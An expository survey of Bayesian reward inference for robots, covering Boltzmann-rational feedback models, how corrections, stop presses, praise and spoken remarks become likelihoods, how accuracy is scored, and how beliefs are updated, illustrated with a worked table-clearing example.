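# Inferring a person's reward parameters from choices and feedback in shared tasks

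## What is being inferred, and how accuracy is measured

Bayesian reward inference is a family of methods for estimating what a person wants from what they do. A reward function gives each way of doing a task a number, which is higher when the person likes the result better. The robot starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions and updates it after each choice, correction or answer from the person. Researchers have tried this approach on simulated cars, assistive arms and exoskeletons for people with paralysis. They usually call the learner a "robot", but the mathematics is the same for a program that learns how its user likes a job done.

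### A table to clear

Suppose a person and a robot arm are clearing a table together. The robot can stack the plates and carry them all at once, which is faster, or carry them one at a time, which breaks fewer. It does not know which the person prefers.

The *state* is everything about the scene that is relevant to the task at one moment, including the positions of the dishes, the robot's arm, and the person's hands. An *action* is what the robot or the person does in one step. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from the first plate to the last, and a *plan* is a trajectory that the robot could carry out. Trajectories can differ in thousands of details that nobody cares about, so the robot describes each one by a few *features*, which are numbers computed from it, such as how fast the table emptied.

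Most work then takes the reward to be a weighted sum of the features, as Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, note in their review of the field. For a trajectory ξ with features φ₁ to φₙ,

R(ξ; θ) = θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θₙφₙ(ξ).

The robot knows the features but has to infer the weights θ, called the *reward parameters*. Its probability distribution over these parameters is called its *belief*.

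On the table there are two features, speed and care, and a single unknown number w:

reward = w × speed + (1 − w) × care.

The person's w is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and the robot starts with a uniform prior of 1/3 on each value. Plan F (fast) has speed 1 and care 0, so its reward is w. Plan G (gentle) has speed 0 and care 1, so its reward is 1 − w. Someone in a hurry, with w = 0.8, gets 0.8 from F and 0.2 from G. Someone with w = 0.2 gets the reverse, and at w = 0.5 the two plans are worth the same.

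### From behaviour to belief

People do not always pick what they like best, so the robot needs a *feedback model*, which gives the probability of each possible response for each possible value of the reward parameters. The probability of a given response, as a function of the parameters, is the *likelihood*, the factor by which Bayes' rule reweights the robot's belief about them.

The usual feedback model is *Boltzmann-rational* choice. The person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × its reward), so that

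P(option | θ) = exp(β R(option; θ)) / Σ exp(β R(other; θ)),

where the sum runs over everything the person could have picked, including the option itself. The number β, the *rationality coefficient*, fixes how reliably better options win. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches perfect choice.

If the person chooses between F and G, the rule reduces to P(F | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2w − 1))). A person with w = 0.8 then picks F with probability 0.65 when β is 1, and 0.95 when β is 5. A person with w = 0.5 picks F with probability 0.5 for any β. So a choice of F is evidence for w = 0.8 over w = 0.2, and the evidence is much stronger if the robot assumes the person is reliable (high β).

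When the person acts step by step, the reward in the exponent becomes the action's Q-value, the expected total reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this version as the typical model of the human, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls it standard. It is appealing in large part because it is convenient. With one extra number, it allows for mistakes and makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones.

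### Where the method came from

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms and identified a difficulty they called degeneracy, where many reward functions make the same observed behaviour optimal. For example, every behaviour is optimal if the reward is zero everywhere. To choose among these functions, they used a heuristic that prefers the one that most sharply distinguishes the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

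*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) has a more modest aim than recovering the expert's reward function. Its algorithm may never find that function, but it produces behaviour that scores close to the expert's under it. Abbeel and Ng had in mind tasks like driving, where people know roughly what matters but find it hard to write down the trade-offs.

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the Bayesian form. It combines a prior over all reward functions with a Boltzmann-type likelihood for the expert's actions, and infers a posterior instead of a single reward function. The motivating example is a small decision problem in which one action leads at random to any of three states. An expert who keeps taking that action might value the first, second or third state, and the behaviour doesn't show which. A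 distribution can represent this ambiguity, which a single answer would hide.

All of this work assumed that the robot only watches while an expert performs the task alone. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes extending inference to interaction, where the robot updates its belief while the joint task is still going on. The robot can then also learn about the reward from a push that moves its arm off course, an order, or even the reward function that a designer wrote for it. Each kind of evidence needs its own likelihood, but the form of the update stays the same.

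### Why keep the whole belief

A single best guess would take less memory than a full belief distribution, and it is enough for choosing what to do now. When the reward is linear in its parameters, a plan's expected reward under the belief equals its reward at the belief's mean. Ramachandran and Amir similarly prove that the policy that is optimal for the mean reward minimises the expected loss.

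A robot that stores only the mean of its belief about w cannot work out whether a question is worth asking or how to weigh the answer properly. For example, one robot may be certain that w = 0.5, while another gives probability 1/2 to w = 0.2 and 1/2 to w = 0.8. The mean is 0.5 in both cases, and each robot expects a reward of 0.5 from either plan. The certain robot would gain nothing by asking the person a question, but the uncertain one could raise its expected reward from 0.5 to 0.8 with one perfectly reliable answer.

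Bıyık (2022), in *Learning from Humans for Adaptive Interaction*, gives two practical reasons for the same conclusion. A belief shows how well the robot has modelled the person, which matters where errors are dangerous, and it lets the robot choose informative questions when answers are hard to collect. Keeping only the most probable value instead of the mean would not help because, as Ramachandran and Amir point out, the posterior typically has several peaks and the tallest represents the rest badly.

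### Three ways to score an inference

Suppose now that the true w is known to be 0.8. How good is a given belief?

One way to measure accuracy is the distance between the estimated and true parameters. In the table example, this is the gap between the belief's mean and 0.8. When there are many weights, researchers mostly report *alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true weight vectors, where 1 is a perfect match. The cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths, which is appropriate because doubling every weight leaves the best plan unchanged.

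*Log loss* scores the whole belief rather than a single estimate taken from it. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the belief assigns to the true parameters. A uniform prior over three values scores ln 3, about 1.10, and certainty in the truth scores 0. *Human irrationality* (2021) uses expected log loss as its main metric and computes it after an exact Bayesian update, so that approximation errors do not affect the result.

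*Regret* measures only what the robot does. It is the true reward of the best available plan minus the true reward of the plan the robot picks.

The three can rank beliefs differently, even in this small case. The table below scores three beliefs against a true w of 0.8. In the last column, the household has bought a trolley, which allows a new plan, M, with speed 0.6 and care 0.8.

| Belief in w = 0.2 / 0.5 / 0.8 | Mean w | Distance | Log loss | Regret, F and G only | Regret, with M |
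|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0.10 / 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B: 0.05 / 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.575 | 0.225 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.16 |
| C: 0.50 / 0.05 / 0.45 | 0.485 | 0.315 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.16 |

Belief C has a better log loss than belief B but leads to the wrong plan, because half of its probability is at the far end. Beliefs A and B are both off the true value, but they still lead to the right plan when F and G are the only options, because any mean above 0.5 selects F, which is what the person wants.

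That no longer holds once the trolley is available. F is still the best plan for this person, at 0.8 against 0.64 for M, but a robot now picks F only if its mean is above 2/3. All three means are lower than that, so the robots all pick M and lose 0.16. The parameter error in belief A was there from the start, but it caused no loss until the new option was added.

Because the robot picks the plan that scores highest under its estimated parameters, its regret can't exceed the parameter error multiplied by the difference in features between the best plan and the chosen one. For belief A with the trolley, this bound is 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18, just above the actual regret of 0.16. A small parameter error therefore guarantees small regret, provided that the features are bounded. Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that if they are unbounded, the lost reward can be arbitrarily large for any alignment below a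 perfect 1.

The reversal also appears in a motion-planning problem. A wheeled robot trades path length against jerk, and the simulated user weights the two equally, at 0.5 each. One estimate puts 0.4 on length and 0.6 on jerk, and the other swaps those weights, so both have an alignment of 0.98. For the first goal location, the first estimate has a regret of 0.08 and the second 0.52. When the goal is moved, the first has a regret of 0.17 and the second 0.

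Alignment and reward can also diverge outside constructed cases. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), the best methods collected 100% of the achievable reward after each simulated driver had answered 20 questions, although the reported alignment was only 0.86. When Wilde and Alonso-Mora drew weights at random for three robot tasks, alignment and reward correlated at 0.41 to 0.45 on average, and the correlation was negative for some pairings of user and task.

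Regret looks like the measure to trust because it is what the person would notice, but how well it carries over to new tasks is less settled. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, computed 200 estimates for each of 40 simulated users in one driving scene, then moved the other car to make five test scenes. A version of regret measured in the training scene correlated at 0.92 with the same quantity in the test scenes, while weight error correlated with test-scene regret at only 0.28. In a navigation task whose features each described one patch of floor, neither measure predicted regret in new tasks. In the later driving experiments by Wilde and Alonso-Mora, the correlation between training and test reward averaged 0.48 across users and scenes and ranged from −0.57 to 0.90. Low regret in one scene is therefore weak evidence of low regret in another,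 so testing in several scenes is a sensible precaution.

Regret also depends on the planner. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that judging a reward function by the behaviour it produces mixes errors in the reward with errors in the search for that behaviour. Wilde and colleagues had this problem when their optimiser sometimes returned a path that was not the best for the given weights, so they had to check its output against a library of precomputed paths.

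### Why so many of the people are simulated

Each of these scores requires the true parameters, which are unknown for a real person. Researchers infer these weights because people find it hard to state them. Experimenters therefore usually simulate the person. They draw a weight vector at random, use a feedback model to generate answers from it, hide the vector from the robot, and compare it with the robot's estimate at the end. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on artificial experts in this way. *Improving User Experience in Preference-Based Optimization of Reward Functions for Assistive Robots* (2024) ran 100 simulated users through 30 rankings for each of three algorithms before any real user saw them.

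A real person's true reward weights are unknown, so the closest substitute for comparing against them is to test how well the learned belief predicts the person's answers. The experimenter sets some answers aside and measures how much probability the belief gives them. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) uses this score alongside alignment. Wilde and Alonso-Mora note that the score is indirect and depends on which questions are held out.

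Studies with real participants tend to be small. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) screened 199 records on human-robot collaboration and kept 20, excluding work with purely simulated feedback. They list ten of those as pilots with fewer than 25 participants and judge that the larger studies did not recruit the kind of people who would use the robots.

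If an experimenter simulates a person's answers with the same rule the robot uses to interpret them, the experiment tests the arithmetic and the choice of questions, but not whether people answer that way. Adding more simulated users does not fix this. Some experiments deliberately generate the answers with a different rule. In Wilde and colleagues' experiment, the robot assumed that the person picks the better of two paths 85% of the time, however close they are, while the simulated person erred more often on close pairs. In the harder of their two driving tasks, three quarters of the runs still came very close to the best path by the eighth question. This is some evidence that the method tolerates one mild error in the feedback model, but the simulated person matched the robot's assumptions in every other respect.

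## Stating how a person's feedback depends on their reward

A choice between two plans is easy to model because the person sees both options and picks one. People clearing a table with a robot also reveal what they want when they push its arm away from a glass, press the stop button, say "careful", or say nothing while the robot carries on. Before the robot can learn from these responses, its designer needs a feedback model that covers each kind.

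### Treating every response as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one method that covers most of these responses. The designer specifies a *choice set*, which is everything the person could have done, and a *grounding function*, ψ, which maps each of those options to robot behaviour. Grounding is necessary because the reward function scores trajectories, not button presses or sentences.

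The person then picks an option according to the reward of the behaviour it stands for, using the Boltzmann rule:

P(c | θ) = exp(β R(ψ(c); θ)) / Σ exp(β R(ψ(c′); θ)),

where c is the response and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set. Some options stand for many trajectories at once. "Avoid the rug" fits any path that stays off the rug, so ψ gives a probability distribution over paths, and R(ψ(c); θ) becomes the expected reward under that distribution.

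Jeon and colleagues derive the Boltzmann rule from the idea of a person who settles for good enough. Suppose we know only that the person's average reward is ε below the best option's. The Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions over the options with that average, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. Each ε corresponds to exactly one β, and a larger ε means a lower β. This derivation is a reason to use the rule when nothing else is known about a person's mistakes, but it is not evidence that people make mistakes in this pattern.

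As β grows without limit, the likelihood becomes a set of constraints. The behaviour corresponding to the chosen option must have at least as much reward as the behaviour corresponding to every other option, and the robot discards any parameters that violate these constraints.

### Likelihoods for five kinds of feedback

The table applies the recipe to five kinds of feedback. In its formulas, E(ξ) stands for exp(β R(ξ; θ)), and ξ_R is the trajectory the robot was following or had just finished.

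| Feedback | Choice set | Grounding | Probability of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration ξ_D | every trajectory the person could have shown | the trajectory itself | E(ξ_D) / Σ E(ξ), over all trajectories ξ |
| Comparison, ξ₁ preferred | ξ₁ and ξ₂ | the trajectory itself | E(ξ₁) / (E(ξ₁) + E(ξ₂)) |
| Physical correction Δq | every push the person could have given | ξ_R, smoothly bent to follow the push | E(ψ(Δq)) / Σ E(ψ(Δq′)), over all pushes Δq′ |
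| Stopping the robot | press stop, or do nothing | stop: ξ_R up to that moment, then standing still (ξ_S); nothing: ξ_R | E(ξ_S) / (E(ξ_S) + E(ξ_R)) |
| Reward (+1) or punishment (−1) | +1 and −1 | +1: ξ_R; −1: the trajectory the person expected (ξ_E) | for +1, E(ξ_R) / (E(ξ_R) + E(ξ_E)) |

Demonstrations and comparisons have the same grounding, so they differ only in their choice sets. In the table-clearing example with β = 5, a person comparing plans F and G chooses F with probability 0.05, 0.50 or 0.95 for w = 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. If the trolley is in the room and the person clears the table themselves, free to use F, G or M, these probabilities fall to 0.03, 0.21 and 0.67. Choosing F counts more heavily against w = 0.5 in the demonstration than in the comparison, because someone who cares equally about speed and care would probably have used the trolley.

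Jeon and colleagues illustrate the same effect on a small grid with a rug and a goal, assuming perfect choices. In their comparison, both paths end at the goal, so the person's answer gives information about the rug but not about how much the goal matters. A demonstrator could have walked elsewhere, so a demonstration that reaches the goal is evidence about both the rug and the goal.

A demonstrator's options are *implicit*, since nobody lists them. The robot can therefore learn from a choice among far more trajectories than it could display. But the designer has to guess which trajectories the person considered, and a bad guess can make the inferred reward wrong.

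Corrections need a more complex grounding. The person moves the arm at one moment, and Δq is the resulting change in its joint positions. The robot looks for the trajectory closest to its original one that keeps the same start and end but passes through the new position. Its measure of closeness links neighbouring moments, so the change fades out smoothly on either side of the push. The robot therefore treats someone who nudges the arm upwards over a glass as asking for a smoothly raised path. Jeon and colleagues also describe a narrower reading, in which the correction implies only that the person's altered path is better than the robot's original. The choice set then has two members, and the correction becomes a comparison.

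Pressing stop is informative because the person could have let the robot continue. Suppose the robot has begun plan F and the person stops it before it lifts the stack. With only two features, standing still scores the same as plan G, because in both cases the table does not empty quickly and nothing breaks. The press is then as informative as choosing G over F, and has probability 0.95, 0.50 or 0.05 for the three values of w. This inference is a little odd, since the person may not want a slow robot either, but it follows from the features and the choice set.

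The recipe extends to evidence that nobody intends as feedback. A designer's reward function can count as a choice among reward functions, grounded in the behaviour it produces in the environment where the designer tested it. An untrodden carpet suggests that the people in the house avoid walking on it. Jeon and colleagues had to alter some of the original methods to fit the recipe. The earlier method for learning from the state of a room adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to it. Their version averages the rewards of those histories and then takes the exponential of the average, which gives different numbers.

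Ratings fit the Boltzmann formula less well. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) lists the rated trajectory as the grounding for every score from 1 to 10. All ten scores then have the same grounded reward, so the formula would make them equally likely and the robot would learn nothing from a rating. The paper's implementation avoids this by training a reward model to predict the score directly. This works, but it treats the rating as a noisy measurement of reward rather than a choice.

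### Labels with a fixed error rate

A trainer who watches the robot and calls each action right or wrong could be modelled in a simpler way. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, assume that each label is correct with a fixed probability C, the *consistency*. If Δ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is optimal is

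C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

Three "right" labels and one "wrong" label give a probability of 0.94 that the action is optimal if C = 0.8, but only 0.60 if C = 0.55. This formula treats each action separately. In their experiments, however, Griffith and colleagues assume that exactly one action is optimal in each state, so a label for one action also changes the probability of the others.

If a trainer's consistency is fixed, large mistakes are as common as small ones. At C = 0.8, the trainer mislabels one action in five, whether the better action is slightly better or much better. Wilde and colleagues' robot also relied on the simplification of a fixed consistency. By contrast, Boltzmann choice with β = 5 gives a 27% chance of picking the worse of two plans when their rewards differ by 0.2, and a 5% chance when they differ by 0.6.

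A more basic difference is that Griffith and colleagues use the labels to infer which action is best in each state, and the robot never estimates reward parameters. If the household buys a trolley, the labels for the old actions don't indicate how good using it would be. But the designer doesn't have to convert "yes, that's right" into an amount of reward by hand for each task, as earlier methods required.

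They tested this on small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated trainer, and compared it with three methods that convert labels into reward. They scored each method by its gain over a learner with no feedback, as a share of the maximum possible reward. With perfect labels after every action, their method gained 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, against 0.58 and 0.16 for the best alternative. When the trainer labelled half the actions and was right 80% of the time, their method still led in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but fell behind in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25). As in much of the work with simulated people, the trainer's errors followed the rule that the method assumes.

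### What silence means

Griffith and colleagues allow for trainers who do not respond to every action. They assume that a trainer is equally likely to respond to any action, good or bad, so silence does not affect the calculation.

Real trainers may not be so indifferent. Some praise good work and ignore the rest, while others speak up only when something goes wrong. *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) credits Loftin and co-authors with a strategy-aware algorithm that infers what a trainer's silence means from their feedback history. He and colleagues describe that earlier model as allowing praise only for the optimal action, which is too strict when the trainer is unsure which action is optimal.

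Their own model gives probabilities to praise, criticism and silence together. Praise is most likely, with probability μ₊, when the robot's action a is the one the trainer prefers, λ. It becomes less likely as the distance between them grows:

P(praise) = μ₊ exp(−(a − λ)² / 2σ²).

Criticism becomes more likely as the robot's action gets further from the preferred one, up to a maximum probability of μ₋, and silence takes the remaining probability. A trainer with μ₊ = 0.9 and μ₋ = 0.3 is silent about 10% of the time when the robot does exactly what they prefer, and about 70% of the time when it is far off. Silence from this trainer is therefore evidence that the action was far from the preferred one, but it would be evidence of the opposite if the two values were swapped. The robot estimates the trainer's feedback habits and preferred action from the same history of responses.

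He and colleagues report that their method did better than a version of Loftin and co-authors' algorithm in several settings, including one in which 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats. The formula requires actions that lie on a scale, so that some can be farther from the preferred action than others. The dog's six possible positions along an edge meet this requirement, but for actions like "stack the plates" and "fetch the trolley", someone would first have to define a distance between them.

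The silence before a correction can also be informative. A person who lets a robot arm move for four seconds before grabbing it has accepted, or at least tolerated, those four seconds. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested whether this timing is useful, using 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. They turned each correction into pairwise preferences. The corrected motion is preferred to the motion it replaced, but isn't assumed to be the best possible. One version of their model also treats each moment before the intervention as slightly worse than the previous one, until the person finds the motion bad enough to correct.

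They had no true reward to compare against, so they measured how well the learned values could locate the goal the person had in mind, using the divergence from a distribution centred on the true goal, where 0 is a perfect match. Comparing the corrected and planned motions moment by moment gave 0.07. Using the motion before the intervention, without the correction itself, gave 0.16. A single comparison between the two whole motions did much worse, at 0.70. The timing model's predictions of when a person would step in were off by 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.18 for the moment-by-moment comparisons. A model combining the two sources did well at both tasks, but not significantly better than the best single source on either. The models were also trained with the true goals, which a robot in someone's kitchen would not have.

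### Praise relative to what the robot usually does

Jeon and colleagues point to experiments by MacGlashan and co-authors in which people judged a robot relative to what they expected of it. MacGlashan and co-authors' algorithm, COACH, therefore treats feedback as a judgement of whether an action improves on the robot's current policy (its present way of choosing actions). For example, a person may praise a clumsy robot for a plain, careful job but give no feedback once it does that job every time, even though they value the job as much as before. A common shortcut is to treat praise as a reward of +1 and criticism as −1 and add them up. A robot that did this would conclude that the job had become less valuable.

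The reward-or-punishment row of the table captures part of this, because a punishment stands for the trajectory the person expected. Suppose the robot uses the trolley, plan M, and the person praises it. With β = 5, the probability of praise depends heavily on the plan they expected:

| Plan the person expected | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (fast) | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| G (gentle) | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

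If the person expected the fast plan, praise is evidence that they care about the plates, but if they expected the gentle plan, the same praise is evidence that they are in a hurry. The robot usually can't observe what the person expected, so it has to assume an expectation or keep a belief about that too. It can reasonably guess that someone who has been watching it expects its recent behaviour to continue, but this is a poor guess for a visitor who has just walked in.

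### Feedback in words

Language could also follow the choice recipe. The choice set is every instruction the person might have given, and each instruction stands for the trajectories consistent with it. A robot that stands still has obeyed "do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The formula compares the instruction with the alternatives, so the robot can infer that standing still is probably not what the person meant.

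Ordinary speech makes this difficult, because nobody can list everything a person might have said. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, avoid the list by treating a remark as a measurement. The robot extracts a sentiment score ζ from the words and works out which features f the remark is about. It then assumes that

ζ = f · θ + noise,

where the noise is Gaussian. Inferring θ becomes a Bayesian linear regression.

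Most of the work is finding f, the features a remark refers to. For "Good job," f holds the features of the trajectory the robot just completed. For "You should have gone to the living room," it holds the features of the alternative trajectory. In "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen," the person names the feature directly. A robot that applied all three remarks to its last trajectory would misinterpret the second and third.

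The kind of feedback a person gives also depends on how well the learner is doing. To see how people teach when they can say anything, Sumers and colleagues paired 208 participants in a game. One player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes without knowing their value, and the other, who could see the values, sent chat messages after each of ten rounds. Evaluations such as "good job" appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions such as "yellow is bad" in 34%, and instructions about what the player should have done in only 6%. Teachers began with descriptions and moved to evaluations as their partners improved, but this trend reversed when scores dropped in the sixth round.

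The regression learned successfully from live human teachers, and a version with extra assumptions about what speakers leave unsaid performed nearly as well as human learners. However, the regression treats "good job" as a measure of how much reward the trajectory earned and doesn't account for what the teacher expected. If praise depends on those expectations, as MacGlashan and co-authors argue, the regression will undervalue things the robot has learned to do well.

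### Comparing outcomes or comparing decisions

Even a plain comparison is ambiguous when the person sees short clips instead of whole plans. Most research since Christiano and co-authors' work in 2017 assumes that people add up the reward within each clip and tend to prefer the higher total. This total is the clip's *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how good the decisions in the clip were. They call the relevant quantity regret, meaning the reward given up within the clip compared with acting optimally. (This is not the regret used earlier to score the robot.) In a task without chance events, a clip's regret is

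V*(start) − [reward within the clip + V*(end)],

where V* is the most reward that anyone could still collect from a given state. Both models put their quantity into the Boltzmann rule, and lower regret is better.

Suppose a robot is carrying a plate, the sink is five steps away, and every step costs 1. In one clip the robot takes two steps towards the sink, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so under the partial return model the person picks at random. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and the second has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With β = 1, the regret model gives a 98% chance that the person prefers the clip in which the robot heads for the sink. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) uses a similar pair of clips to argue that most readers would share that preference.

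The two models agree when people compare complete plans from the same starting point. V*(start) is then the same for both plans and there is no reward left to collect at the end, so the plan with the higher total reward also has the lower regret. This is why the models agree on the choice between F and G. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* that the difference also mostly disappears when people train language models, because that work usually treats each answer as a single decision.

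When people compare clips, the choice of feedback model affects what the robot can learn. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step raises the partial returns of two equally long clips by the same amount, so comparisons based on partial return don't change. But the best behaviour can change completely. The robot should hurry to the sink if the reward is −1 per step, but stay away from it as long as possible if the reward is +1. Someone who answers by regret would respond differently in these two cases, so the robot can use their answers to tell the cases apart.

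Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a deterministic task, and the regret model described them better than partial return did. This supports the intuition behind the sink example, but one task is limited evidence of how people compare clips in general. The regret model also assumes that people can judge how well things could have gone from each state, which is difficult, and in an unfamiliar task they may have no idea.

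If people answer by regret but the robot assumes partial return, the robot fits a score for each step so that the scores add up to minus the regret. This score is the optimal advantage, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other, but the robot treats it as the reward. The mistake may do little harm in the same room, because the best action still gets the highest score. But if someone moves a table into the robot's way, the scores still describe progress along the old route.

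Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to reduce the mismatch by changing how people answer. In one experiment, they gave people the information needed to apply the chosen model. They describe this as a proof of concept, because it requires knowing the reward function the robot is trying to learn. In another, they trained people to follow a particular model. They also changed the question people answered, which brought answers closer to either model, but the effect was significant only for certain models in certain settings. A designer can therefore shape the feedback model to some extent through instructions and wording, although a small change of wording may not be enough.

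### Learning from six kinds of feedback

If different kinds of feedback carry different information, a robot might do better by using several. Metz and colleagues tested this in ten simulated environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and highway driving. They used the known reward and expert agents to generate six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. A description gives the average reward of a cluster of similar situations. For each kind of feedback, they trained a neural network to predict reward, then trained a new agent on the predicted rewards.

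Other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice in this field, across the environments. Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions generally did best, though demonstrations beat them in one swimming task. Descriptions also lost less accuracy than ratings and comparisons when the experimenters added noise.

Some of that success probably comes from how the experiment generated descriptions. Each of the 10,000 descriptions gave the learner a reward value for a small region of the task, while a comparison showed only which of two clips of up to 50 steps was better. No person could describe 10,000 clusters of joint angles and velocities and give each a number, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting this feedback from people would be hard.

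They also changed the choice set for demonstrations, comparing each one with random behaviour rather than with everything the expert could have done. In their tests, this worked better than comparing it with other imperfect attempts. Reward models learned from demonstrations and corrections correlated less well with the true reward than the others did. But in the humanoid walking task, agents came close to expert performance despite low correlations. Wilde and Alonso-Mora found a similar gap between alignment and reward.

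Metz and colleagues got mixed results from combining all six kinds of feedback. They averaged the six reward models, with and without extra weight for the more certain ones. In one running task, the combination matched the best single kind. In a walking task, it did no better than the single kinds did on average, and sometimes worse. In earlier trials with five kinds of feedback, every pair without corrections did better than either of its members alone. Corrections were the weakest kind in those trials, and including them lowered the average.

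But averaging finished reward models is a crude way to combine evidence. If the responses are independent given the reward parameters, Jeon and colleagues' formalism lets the robot multiply their likelihoods, each with its own choice set, grounding and β. A vague response then has little effect on the result because its likelihood is nearly flat. Metz and colleagues' results are therefore a reason for caution about simple averaging, but they don't show how well a joint likelihood would work with six kinds of real human feedback.

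### What to settle before choosing a model

The designer first needs to know what the person saw. The formula for stopping compares standing still with the path the robot had planned, but the person usually can't see that path. For example, the person might press the stop button because they think the robot will hit a glass, when it was about to steer around the glass. The robot would then count the press as evidence against a path the person would have liked. Showing the next few seconds of planned motion on a screen would make the formula more accurate without changing the mathematics.

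The responses available to the person matter just as much. If the stop button is the only control, pressing it means that standing still seemed better than carrying on. If the person could also have pushed the arm, pressing stop suggests that no available push would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues call this choice between types of feedback a *meta-choice*, and model it with its own Boltzmann rule and rationality coefficient. They simulated a robot near lava, with a person who could either correct its path or switch it off. When every correction led through the lava, the person switched the robot off, and a robot that took into account the person's choice not to correct it became more certain that lava was bad.

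The same reasoning misleads the robot when people don't choose the kind of feedback deliberately. When the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random and the robot assumed a deliberate choice, the robot's belief moved far from the correct one and its regret was high. Someone who always presses the stop button because it is the only control they remember would cause the same problem. With such people, it is safer for the robot to ignore which kind of feedback they used and learn only from the response itself.

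It also has to be clear what the person was judging. "Good" might refer to the last movement, the whole job, or an improvement on yesterday. When the robot asks for feedback, the designer can word the question to narrow this down, as in "Which of these finished tables would you rather have?" or "In which clip did the robot make better decisions?" When the person gives feedback unprompted, the robot may need to consider more than one interpretation until later responses favour one.

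## Updating the belief after each response

When the person responds, the robot multiplies its belief in each value of θ by the likelihood of that response and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new belief in θ = P(response | θ) × old belief in θ / Σ P(response | θ′) × old belief in θ′,

where the sum runs over every possible value θ′. The result serves as the old belief when the next response arrives. As long as each response depends only on θ and the options on offer, the robot can then discard the response itself, because the belief retains everything it revealed about θ.

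### Three choices between F and G

Suppose β = 2. A person choosing between the fast plan F and the gentle plan G picks G with probability 0.769, 0.5 or 0.231 when w is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, respectively. The robot starts by giving each value of w a probability of 1/3, and the person picks G. The robot multiplies each 1/3 by the matching probability of picking G, which gives 0.256, 0.167 and 0.077. These add up to 0.5, so the robot divides each by 0.5 to get the second row of this table.

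| Choices so far | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 | Mean w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.50 |
| G | 0.512 | 0.333 | 0.154 | 0.39 |
| G, then G | 0.660 | 0.280 | 0.060 | 0.32 |
| G, then F | 0.294 | 0.413 | 0.294 | 0.50 |

Each choice of G multiplies the odds of w = 0.2 against w = 0.8 by 3.3, and each choice of F divides them by 3.3. The order of the choices therefore doesn't affect the final odds.

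Opposite choices only partly cancel out. After G and then F, the mean is back at 0.5, but the robot now puts more weight near w = 0.5 than it did under the prior. This is because someone who values speed and care equally gives this pair of answers with probability 0.25, compared with 0.18 for someone at either extreme.

### When there are too many values to list

Real weights are continuous, and there are usually several. The simplest approach is a *grid*, in which the robot picks evenly spaced values for each weight and applies the same arithmetic to every combination. This works well for one or two weights, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of weights. With 50 values per weight, two weights give 2,500 combinations and five give more than 300 million. The main error comes from the spacing, because the robot can't give any probability to a value between grid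 points. Dragan describes a coarser version for predicting other drivers, in which the robot groups people into a few driving styles and keeps a belief over the styles.

*Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) replaces the grid with a random walk that spends more time where the belief is high. In the Metropolis-Hastings version, the robot holds a current value θ, proposes a nearby value θ′, and computes the ratio of the probability of θ′ to that of θ. It moves to θ′ if the ratio is above 1, and otherwise moves with a probability equal to the ratio. The values it visits form a sample from the belief. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies MCMC to a passenger's weights on different aspects of a ride, and the car uses the average of the samples on the next trip.

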